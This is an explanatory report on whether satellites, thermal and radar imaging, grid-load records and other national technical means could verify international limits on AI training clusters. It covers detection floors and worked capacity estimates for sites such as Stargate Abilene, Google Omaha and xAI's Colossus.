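# Verifying limits on AI training clusters by satellite and other national technical means

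## What national technical means are, and what they would have to watch

National technical means are the tools a state uses to monitor another country's compliance with a treaty without entering that country. The phrase comes from the nuclear arms control agreements of the 1970s, and reconnaissance satellites are the best-known example. Researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether the same tools could verify that a state is keeping a promise to limit the large computing facilities where companies train the most capable AI models.

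No agreement currently limits AI training clusters. The US-China summit of September 2026 produced a channel for AI incidents and a plan for talks (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). President Trump announced "joint guardrails" in November but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The evidence on outside observation therefore comes from older missile treaties and from data centers whose owners have had no such treaty to evade. A state trying to cheat would reveal less to observers than these owners do.

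### The parts of a training cluster

A developer trains an AI model by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its numerical parameters a little at each step. The most capable models require far more computation than a single chip can do, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. A training cluster is a large set of AI chips networked closely enough to train one model together.

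The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. A fast network connects them because they have to exchange results repeatedly during training. This need for fast links helps distinguish large-scale training from other computing, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a longer study by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours an international agreement against building superintelligence.) Electricity comes in through a substation and transformers, usually with generators in reserve. Nearly all of it turns into heat, which a cooling plant of chillers, fans or evaporative towers removes from the building. An overhead camera can photograph the building, the cooling plant and the substation, but not the chips or the network.

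Estimates of a cluster's size often use two units, IT power and H100-equivalents. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other building loads. A grid connection serves the whole site, so anyone estimating its chips from its electricity use first has to subtract the share used by pumps, fans and lights. H100-equivalents adjust for differences in speed between chips from different makers and generations. One H100-equivalent is the processing speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. A site with 10,000 chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100, counts as 25,000 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and network speed, so two sites with the same count may differ in what they can train.

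Proposed limits use a compute threshold, which is the amount of computation or the processing speed above which an agreement forbids or regulates an activity. The amount of computation is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Processing speed is the number of those steps per second (FLOP/s). A simple product connects them:

computation (FLOP) = number of chips × speed of each chip (FLOP/s) × share of that speed in actual use × time in seconds

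*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the most powerful systems of that year took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number format common in training. If a developer gets 40 percent of that speed in practice, 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, and 1,000 reach it in about nine and a half months. A limit on computation therefore differs from a limit on cluster size, because a smaller cluster can complete the same forbidden run by taking longer.

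People propose limits on computing power because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for focusing on compute. Compute is necessary, and the amount used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. It is detectable, since large-scale development takes large physical facilities. It is excludable, because a government can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. It is quantifiable. And it is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Detectability matters most for observation from outside, but it depends on scale. A cluster that fills a campus is easier to detect than one that fits into a corner of an ordinary warehouse.

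### What a limit could forbid

If an agreement capped the computation that goes into any one training run, an observer would have to know what the chips had been doing and for how long. That is difficult because, as MIRI points out, most chips that run AI models can also train them. A state under suspicion could say that its chips were only doing inference (running finished models for users), and the building would look the same either way.

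A cap on the size of the cluster removes that problem. The operator breaks the rule by having too much capacity in one place, whatever the chips are doing, so the observer only needs to estimate capacity. Wasil and colleagues also mention limits on networking as an alternative to limits on capacity, but only an inspector could check the speed of the cables inside a building. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller clusters. The better they get, the less an observer can infer from the size of any single site about what a state can train. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, lists this trend among the difficulties for inspectors who look for hidden sites.

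States could also agree to shut clusters down without removing the chips. This is probably the easiest limit to confirm from outside, because a large facility draws a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat when running, and very little of either when idle. It is also the easiest to reverse, because the chips, network and cooling plant stay in place and a restart requires no construction that a satellite could photograph.

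Dismantling the clusters, or moving their chips to monitored sites, makes a reversal slower and more conspicuous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, proposes bringing every cluster above a small size, and the vast majority of AI chips, into monitored facilities. Inspectors and cameras would cover those facilities, so outside observers would look instead for undeclared facilities, which are sites with restricted chips that the state has not reported. Finding out whether any chips are missing requires chip accounting, which compares how many AI chips manufacturers have made with how many have a known owner and site. Satellite images would help little with this count, because a roof looks much the same whether the racks beneath it are full or empty.

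### National technical means, in treaties and in AI governance

In arms control, national technical means are the monitoring a state does with its own equipment from outside the monitored country. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the term covered satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering in the nuclear agreements of the early 1970s. Seismographs can detect an underground nuclear test but not a training run, for which the useful signals are heat, electrical equipment and building work. Treaties can also add cooperative measures, which the monitored state takes to make itself easier to observe, such as displaying equipment in the open.

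Writers on AI have adopted the term and broadened its meaning. Wasil and colleagues collected ten ways to detect a breach of an AI agreement and sorted them by whose consent the observer needs.

| Class | Methods | Whose consent the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Nobody's in the suspected state, or very little |
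| Access-dependent methods | Inspections of data centers, of chip factories and of AI developers | The suspected state's, to let inspectors in |
| Hardware-dependent methods | Chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden uses | That of states and manufacturers, to rules on chip design |

Only part of the first class would count as national technical means in a treaty. Remote sensing clearly would, since it uses satellites and aircraft to detect cooling units, the movement of equipment, and heat. Energy monitoring is a mixed case, since Wasil and colleagues include grid data obtained by spies as well as readings from measuring devices. The other three methods fall outside the treaty meaning. Whistleblowers are employees, contractors or neighbours who report a hidden site. Customs records can reveal a surge of chip imports into a region that its declared facilities do not explain,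 and banks can flag large purchases of specialised hardware. A government can start using all five methods without the suspected state's approval, so it is sensible to group them when planning a verification system, although the group includes both satellites in orbit and employees whom the suspected state can arrest.

In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means. Such a rule is far easier to write for satellites than for informants, and Wasil and colleagues concede that a determined government might block its employees from reaching a verifying authority. Customs and bank records cover only goods and payments that cross a border or pass through a cooperating bank, and a country that makes its own chips can avoid both. Like chip accounting, these records should supplement observation from outside.

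The classification is also a starting list, not based on measurements. Wasil and colleagues compiled it from the literature and informal interviews with experts, and they say the process was not systematic. For each method, they give precedents from other fields, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's use of satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities. Such precedents show that an agency can use the tool, but working out how small a cluster it would find requires physical estimates and tests.

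### Four questions about a site

Whatever the agreement forbids, an observer outside the country must answer some or all of four questions: whether a site exists, how large it is, what it is running, and how fast it could grow. Evidence that settles one question may be useless for another. For example, a satellite image can prove that a data center exists without revealing anything about the model being trained there.

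Monitors have to search for clusters to establish that they exist, and each monitoring method has a detection floor, the smallest facility it finds reliably. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are. This is plausible, but it concerns secret work and the draft offers no test of it. For finding hidden clusters, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests satellite and aerial images, including infrared, along with news reports, social media posts and the records of companies that supply data centers, which need many specialised components besides chips. Baker and colleagues expect the images and public reports to work best in combination with inspections of suspect sites. If they are right, overhead images mainly produce leads, and an observer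 with no right to inspect has to follow them up some other way.

Observers have to infer a cluster's size from things that scale with the number of chips, above all electricity use. Wasil and colleagues argue that someone who could measure the energy reaching a data center with reasonable accuracy could estimate its processing speed and compare that with the limit, though such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The estimate also depends on knowing what kind of machines the electricity powers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the study behind MIRI's summary, Scher and Thiergart warn that methods based on a whole data center's power draw would fail if the building also housed other kinds of power-hungry computing. They would have states keep the two apart, which only an agreement could require.

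The hardest thing to learn about a site from a distance is what it is running. Training and inference differ in their patterns of power use and network traffic, and MIRI describes how verifiers might learn to tell them apart, but the method works much better if verifiers first get temporary access to sample workloads from the data center. Such access requires cooperation, so it falls outside national technical means in the treaty sense. Wasil and colleagues also list software-level violations among those that these means are poorly suited to identify. An observer can still use a site's size to set an upper bound on the computation it has done. At 40 percent of full speed, 1,000 H100-equivalents perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so a site of that size that has been running for a month cannot by itself have completed a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. This bound can clear small or new sites of suspicion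 but not large ones, even if their work is innocent, and it is less useful if several sites can train one model together.

The remaining question is how quickly a state that is inside the limit today could exceed it, and whether the other parties would have time to respond. Rebuild time is the time a state needs to bring shut, dismantled or stored capacity back into use, or to add capacity beyond the limit. Arms control writers call this breakout time. Warning time is what remains of the rebuild time once the observer has noticed the effort and recognised what it is. Noticing and recognising are separate steps, because an analyst may see a building site months before anything identifies it as a data center.

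Suppose that the two steps together take three months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the fastest completed construction of a frontier data center at around four months and the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale one at 12 months. The same observer would have about one month of warning in the first case and nine in the second. If the state only had to switch idle chips back on, the observer might not learn of the restart until the cluster was already running. A low limit could also shorten the warning, since a cluster just above it may be quicker to build than the giant sites behind those figures.

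Wasil and colleagues ask for warning signs that are reliable and that appear before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. The time this allows can change during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which a leading and a following state both stop advancing their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. A secret programme that starts late in the pause has more computing power than one that starts early, so it takes less time to catch up with the leader. The visible gap between the two states' models stays the same throughout, so it doesn't show that the time to respond is shrinking. The result comes from a calibrated model, and its timing depends most on the assumed growth of compute and cost of monitoring. The mechanism is simple enough to matter for any limit that stops training but lets states keep installing chips, so a six-month search may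 be quick enough in the first year of such an agreement but too slow in the third.

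## Physical estimates: which signals a cluster gives off, and down to what size

Nearly all the electricity a training cluster draws becomes heat, because chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy. The operator has to remove that heat as fast as the cluster produces it, so a site that draws 10 megawatts (MW) must remove about 10 MW of heat for as long as it runs. An outside observer can therefore look for the power supply and cooling equipment.

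*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, estimates that 70 to 90 percent of a typical site's power goes to the computing hardware and most of the rest to cooling. Chillers pass the heat from the racks to the outside air, while cooling towers remove it by evaporating water.

A standard Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use about one kilowatt per chip to estimate the cluster size below which each detection method stops working. By their figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 MW and fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. That is 5 kilowatts of heat per square metre, around five times what the midday sun delivers to the same area. A roof cannot shed that much heat on its own, so operators of large sites usually install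 fans, chillers or cooling towers outside, where overhead cameras can photograph them.

### Visible-light images

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight. Their resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 metres, which is sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) lists the best commercial cameras at about 30 to 50 centimetres. A building of 2,000 square metres covers 20 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image and more than 20,000 at 30 centimetres.

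At a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst can usually pick out data halls, substations, rows of generators and cooling towers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. To see the small fans on air-cooled chillers, the analyst needs a resolution of about 30 centimetres or better. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its directory of AI data centers relies on a combination of three features: cooling units with fans on top, backup generators in a row beside the building, and a substation nearby. A warehouse may be as large, but it tends to have only trucks and loading bays around its edges.

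At some sites, at least one of the three features is not visible. Substations in China are often inside plain rectangular buildings, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors worldwide. Amazon's standard data center building has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI estimates that one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

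A state can take satellite photographs without permission, although cloud can spoil them. Aircraft and drones can resolve details of a few centimetres and photograph a building from the side, but the monitored state can close its airspace to them. They also record only a building's exterior, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to have much the same difficulty as satellites with small sites.

Photographs show construction better than operation. Clearing, foundations, steelwork, roofing and cooling equipment follow one another over many months, and the foundations can even indicate how many rows of racks the operator plans to install. After completion, parked cars may be the only sign that anyone is using the building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about sites on the seabed, where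 construction and maintenance are easier to see than operation.

### Thermal infrared and radar

Thermal infrared sensors record heat from surfaces, so they can help distinguish a running site from an idle one, day or night. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published a 3.5-metre resolution image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out by their warmth, and the company says the image clearly shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. The announcement does not compare the image with the mine's operating records, so for now this is a vendor's claim, but it is plausible because a chiller rejecting megawatts of heat has to be warmer than one that is switched off.

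SatVu launched a second satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, also with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful signatures at that resolution but leaves testing this to future research. At 3.5 metres, a building of 2,000 square metres covers about 160 pixels, and a 12-metre shipping container covers only two or three. An analyst could tell which end of a medium-sized data center is warm, but could hardly distinguish a container full of chips from any other warm object of that size.

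Thermal images can also be taken without consent. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for detecting data centers that look like other kinds of buildings, because the heat is difficult to mask, though they add that a state could cool a site in ways that make less of the heat visible. A bigger problem is that steelworks, chemical plants and bitcoin mines also give off heat around the clock, so heat alone is little more than a reason to look at a building more closely.

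The method is more useful for an agreement that shuts down known clusters, because the observer already knows what the building is and only has to check that it stays cold. However, a site that is cold during one satellite pass may be running the next day, so the observer would need frequent and irregular passes. These are harder to arrange with a few specialised satellites than with the large fleets that take ordinary photographs. Some of those fleets could already photograph the whole planet daily in 2021, according to the Federal Foreign Office.

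Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through most cloud, and can follow construction through a rainy season. The sharpest commercial ones listed in 2021 had a resolution of 25 centimetres, but only in scenes a few kilometres across, which suits monitoring a known site better than searching a whole country. The echo depends on the target's shape and material, not its temperature, so radar cannot distinguish a running data center from an idle one. Warehouses and factories are at least as easy to confuse with data centers in radar images as in photographs. It is still unclear how well radar works on data centers in practice, and the Federation of American Scientists lists it among the sensors that researchers should assess next.

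### Electricity load and on-site generation

An observer with access to a utility's records could look for customers whose electricity consumption is high and nearly constant. Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, but a data center's consumption barely changes over the day. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this flat load as characteristic of computing facilities.

At 10 MW, several other kinds of customer have the same pattern, including aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match because they are also buildings full of chips. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has identified 137 of them in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW and as much as 500 MW at a single site. A 10 MW load is easy to find in a utility's records, but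 it is therefore not enough to identify an AI cluster. At 1 MW, similar customers also include hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. Millions of ordinary customers in the United States alone draw about 100 kilowatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten also say that power monitoring requires the cooperation of utilities, which a suspected state could forbid, whereas Wasil and colleagues classify it as a national technical means. Both accounts can be right, since a state may well steal a foreign utility's records, but it could not plan a verification system around a source that the other side might cut off at any time. Utility data would be more dependable as a cooperative measure, with each state agreeing to hand over the load records of its largest electricity customers.

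Records of grid load also miss any site that generates its own power. On-site generation need not look suspicious, because US policy has begun to encourage it for data centers. However, the generating equipment may be visible in photographs. Gas turbines are larger than backup generators and have cylindrical exhaust stacks, which appear as circles from above. Their exhaust is also hot, so a thermal image might show which turbines are running.

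The clearest case so far is xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines, but in April 2025 aerial photographs commissioned by opponents of the turbines showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists argues that satellite images could have supported the same count. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The location of Colossus was already public, so the case shows that outsiders can count large generators at a known site, but not that they could find an unknown site by its generators.

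On-site generation is also less revealing at small sites. A plant that supplies 100 MW is large enough to stand out in a satellite image, while a one-megawatt diesel generator looks like a hospital's backup generator. Even large sites do not always have a visible plant, because their power may come from a station many kilometres away.

### Signals collection and sensors near the site

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications without the monitored state's consent, but a training run offers little to intercept. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data as they adjust the model's parameters together, but they do so over the cluster's internal network. The site's outside connection carries modest, intermittent traffic: downloads of training data, software updates, and copies of the model sent to storage elsewhere. Any company that moves a lot of data produces similar traffic, and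 an operator can eliminate it by cutting the cluster off from outside networks. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore give no minimum size for this method. They do not count what people say about a site in calls and messages, which may well be more informative than the machines' own traffic.

Cooling compressors and fans also make noise and shake the ground, and computing equipment emits electromagnetic radiation. Seismographs in other countries could not pick up such faint vibrations, but a sensor close to the building might. Such a sensor could be especially valuable at an underground site, where photographs show very little. But someone has to place it there, with the state's permission or covertly, and pumps and air conditioning in other buildings vibrate too. Koopmanschap and Barten treat these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion about a particular place, not to search for sites.

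### The size ladder

How much of this an observer can detect depends on the cluster's size. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four sizes, each a tenth of the one before. They describe the equipment in detail for the three smaller sizes, and the top row of the table extends their figures to the largest. The last column gives Pilz and Heim's estimates of how many data centers of all kinds existed worldwide, with 70 percent confidence ranges.

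| H100-equivalents | Power drawn | Cooling equipment | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment or load | Data centers above this power (July 2023 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Many cooling towers or chillers | Few; smelters and the largest bitcoin mines draw as much power | 110 to 225 |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly far larger buildings, such as big hospitals and campuses | 335 to 1,325 |
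| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or on a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | No estimate |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Two to six small cooling units with outdoor condensers | Any building with packaged air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts are old. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Pilz and Heim considered their own count of sites above 10 MW probably too low, because it leaves out some company-owned and Chinese facilities. The largest sites have also become much larger since then. Epoch AI now covers 96 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, an average of about 157 MW each. Sites of this size are far larger than any whose detection is doubtful.

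The important change in the table is the switch in cooling equipment between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. Tall, ground-mounted cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States in 2018, about 43 percent of commercial buildings above 200,000 square feet (roughly 18,500 square metres) had a cooling tower, compared with about 3 percent of smaller ones, according to the EIA's *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024). A 10 MW cluster fits into a building about a ninth of that size, so Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an array of towers beside it would look out of place.

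More small buildings than large ones have cooling towers, despite the lower percentage. The EIA (2021) estimated that the country had about 49,000 commercial buildings above 200,000 square feet and almost 5.9 million below. Even at 3 percent, well over 100,000 of the smaller buildings have a cooling tower, compared with about 21,000 of the large ones. If an analyst flagged every modest building with a tower, the list would be too long to manage. The argument works only if the analyst can also judge the size of the equipment and recognise that it is too powerful for the building. Most of the towers on small buildings are probably compact rooftop units, which should help, but the EIA's figures do not include tower size.

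At 1,000 H100-equivalents this mismatch disappears. Removing one megawatt of heat takes about 280 tons of refrigeration, and an air-cooled chiller typically handles a few hundred tons, so one or two would be enough. About 3 percent of US commercial buildings, which account for 19 percent of commercial floor space, have central chillers. At 100 H100-equivalents the whole facility fits into a 12-metre container, with condensers like those of an ordinary air-conditioning system. Packaged air conditioning of that kind cools 43 percent of US commercial buildings, so a photograph would show nothing distinctive.

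### A detection floor of about 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them, but might miss smaller ones. They base this on the change in cooling equipment and on a test in which an image classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW and missed the four below. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW.

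They acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single open analysis, which can show that detection is possible at that size but cannot rule it out for smaller sites. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities, so the smallest site a well-equipped state can detect could be below 10 MW.

The smallest detectable size could also be higher. Epoch AI estimates that seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, can remove about 210 MW of heat. That is 15 MW per fan, so a 10 MW site could in principle need only one fan of that size, which is much less conspicuous than the arrays at the largest sites. The argument also depends on fans being visible, and Amazon's buildings without visible fans may well draw more than 10 MW. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that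 analysts could find even sites of 50 to 100 MW or more without knowing where to look, because the buildings might be too generic.

That doubt comes from a trained analyst's experience with two known sites, not from an attempted search, so it does not refute the classifier test. Someone who can recognise a 10 MW data center in a picture may still be unable to pick it out among all the buildings in a country. For now it seems safest to treat 10 MW as the size at which a data center starts to have recognisable equipment, and to leave open how often a search would find one. Photographs and power records fail for different reasons, so combining them should help. A building that looks ordinary may still have a suspicious load, and the few buildings that stand out on both counts deserve attention first.

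Deliberate concealment makes the estimate much worse. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect this to be difficult at the upper end. They give no probability and describe the uncertainty as large. This is still a serious gap for an agreement, because 10,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about a month.

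Whether the floor is low enough depends on the limit. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, would forbid processing speeds above 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, that means 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, so a site in breach would be at or above the floor. Both proposals would also require licences from 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 100 and 1,000 H100s, where photographs and load records are of little use. The draft treaty by MIRI researchers would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, which draw about 20 kilowatts. Satellites could help enforce the highest of these limits, but enforcing the lower ones would have to depend on chip accounting, informants and inspections. The floor is in megawatts, so as newer chips do more computation per megawatt, a site too small to find will be able to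 train larger models.

### Chip type and workload

A kilowatt of electricity becomes a kilowatt of heat in any chip. The chillers and transformers at the Rockdale bitcoin mine are warm for the same reason as those at an AI data center, and a thermal image records only how warm they are, not which kind of chip is running. The buildings don't show this either. Pilz and Heim note that AI and general-purpose clusters sit in similar data centers and use comparable servers, and that it can be hard to tell them apart without knowing the hardware.

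When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site uses, it infers them from the site's owner and the chips that company was acquiring about three months before the site opened. For a Microsoft data center operational by the second quarter of 2025, for example, it assumes Nvidia's B200. This method is sensible for American companies whose purchases analysts follow closely, but it would be much weaker for an undeclared facility, whose owner may be unknown and whose chips may have come from old stock. A wrong guess matters because computing power per megawatt varies so much. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028.

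An observer who knew what chips a cluster contained still could not tell whether they were being used for training or inference. The two differ mostly in the traffic between the chips and in rapid swings in power use as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. The traffic stays inside the building, and the power swings can last only seconds. A satellite passes over a few times a day at best, heavy cooling equipment warms and cools too slowly to follow the swings, and a meter that records hourly totals averages them out.

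## Satellite tracking of known data centers

The most detailed public estimates of the size of known data centers come from Epoch AI, whose analysts combine satellite images with permits and company statements. Their results give an idea of how accurately outsiders can measure a site that its owner is not trying to hide.

### From satellite images to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI usually learns of new sites from company announcements, news outlets, social media and commercial databases. If a source names only a city or county, an analyst searches that area in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, the analysts looked there for freshly cleared land and found buildings with the same design as those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They sometimes find neighbouring sites by accident, as they did with Amazon and Microsoft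 data centers while looking for Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio. If the images do not settle the location, analysts can often find it from a permit that lists a street address.

The analysts then date the stages of construction. Free Sentinel-2 images are frequent enough to show when land clearing began and when a roof went on. To see equipment, they buy sharper images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus, or pay for a satellite to take new ones. They sometimes add video and thermal images from drones, which help establish when a site started running.

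The sharper images allow the analysts to identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and this model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its visible features. Two formulas turn the result into power:

IT power = heat capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

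total power of the site = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling units must also remove. Peak power usage effectiveness is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Without better information, the analysts assume 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

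Generators and substations provide a cross-check. An air quality permit usually lists the number and capacity of the backup generators, which owners often size to carry the whole site's peak load. This is becoming less common at the largest AI data centers, so relying on a generator count alone could underestimate such a site's size.

The last step converts power into computing capacity, beginning with the number of chips:

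number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and other IT equipment

Epoch AI converts these chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which most frontier training runs now use. An H100 reaches almost 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in this format, about twice the speed assumed above for compute thresholds. Comparing these estimates with a legal limit therefore requires checking which number format the limit refers to.

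### Stargate Abilene as a worked example

OpenAI uses a data center in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe developed the site, and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists eight buildings there, each with 103 MW of IT power, for a total of 824 MW.

The analysts assume the first building holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Dividing 103 MW by 50,000, and then by 1.14 to account for IT equipment outside the AI servers, gives about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. The building's estimated capacity is 127,000 H100-equivalents, so each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s. Eight such buildings total 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

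Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, including cooling. Some came from direct reports of power capacity and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

The start of operation was harder to date. Land clearing began at the end of May 2024. In an image from 26 September 2025, the first building looked finished and had many cars neatly parked beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. Crusoe announced a few days later that the first phase was live. In March 2026 the third and fourth buildings also looked complete, although there were fewer cars. But on 22 April Oracle gave the site's operational capacity as 200 MW, which matches only the first two buildings, so Epoch AI dated the opening of the other two to late May. An observer with only the photographs could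 easily have dated it two months too early.

In September 2026 Oracle reported that it had delivered six buildings totaling 618 MW, an average of 103 MW each. This confirms the number of buildings, but it is weak evidence for the cooling model because Crusoe had already published the 103 MW figure. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, which make up a quarter of the site's estimated capacity. Epoch AI estimated that they would be finished on 1 November, assuming they would take as long as an earlier building had from the same stage.

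A foreign observer might not have company figures. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For a site estimated at 824 MW, that means a range of about 590 to 1,150 MW. If the observer also knew the chip type, the range would be 730,000 to 1.43 million H100-equivalents. Such an estimate could show that a state had broken a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but it would be of little use for checking a limit of one million, which falls within the range.

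### Checks against permits and company claims

A permit for Google's Omaha site allowed a direct test of the cooling model. The model had estimated the capacity of one building's seven cooling towers at about 210 MW. The permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by standard industry conversions. Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in only one other case, and that estimate was also almost exact.

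The computers in the building may need far less cooling than the seven towers can provide. Epoch AI's entry for Omaha lists each building at 79 MW of IT power, less than half of the heat the towers can remove. An owner may install extra cooling as backup, for hot days, or for more powerful chips later. Even a perfect estimate of cooling capacity can therefore leave the IT power uncertain.

At other sites, the analysts could compare the model only with less direct evidence, such as a known number of chips. Its predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values based on this evidence. This range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data after initially finding larger errors. Based on product specifications alone, the real capacity could be between half and twice the prediction.

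Misidentifying equipment can distort a capacity estimate more than mismeasuring it. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because the figure was implausibly high for a building of that size. A mistake that only doubled the estimate for a small building might well have gone unnoticed.

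Satellite images can still reveal very large exaggerations. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis had reached one gigawatt. But a satellite image published by Epoch AI's researchers showed only about 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. SemiAnalysis' *From Tokens to Burgers*, which also draws on satellite images and cooling equipment, estimated that the site was on course for about 400 MW of IT power. The two estimates roughly agree and are far below a gigawatt, which makes the claim very doubtful. Epoch AI listed the site at 1,246 MW of IT power by late November, so Musk seems to have announced the gigawatt months before the site reached it.

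Forecasts are less reliable than measurements, even for well-documented sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that Abilene would pass one gigawatt of total power in July 2026. According to Epoch's later records, only four of the site's eight buildings were running that month, totaling about 590 MW. At 147 MW per building, the site needs seven running buildings to pass one gigawatt, which Epoch now expects in November.

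### Images against announcements at Ajman and Colossus

In a study published by the Federation of American Scientists, a trained imagery analyst followed two sites and compared what was visible in satellite photographs with what companies and utilities had announced. The study focuses on reading the images and leaves out the power calculations. The analyst had also contributed to Epoch AI's directory, so the two projects are not fully independent. The study covers only hyperscale data centers, which it defines as those with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 MW.

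The table lists the resolution an analyst needs for each feature. The study presents these descriptions as guidelines because designs vary between companies and countries.

| Feature | Resolution needed | Appearance from above | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, site outline, large roofs | 10 metres | Changes between successive images | Other large buildings start the same way |
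| Data hall | About 50 centimetres | Largest building on the site, with a flat, often pale roof | Warehouses look similar |
| Substation | About 50 centimetres | Grey lot with thin steel frames and transformers | May be indoors, or may serve a neighbour |
| Gas turbines | About 50 centimetres | Large units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be elsewhere |
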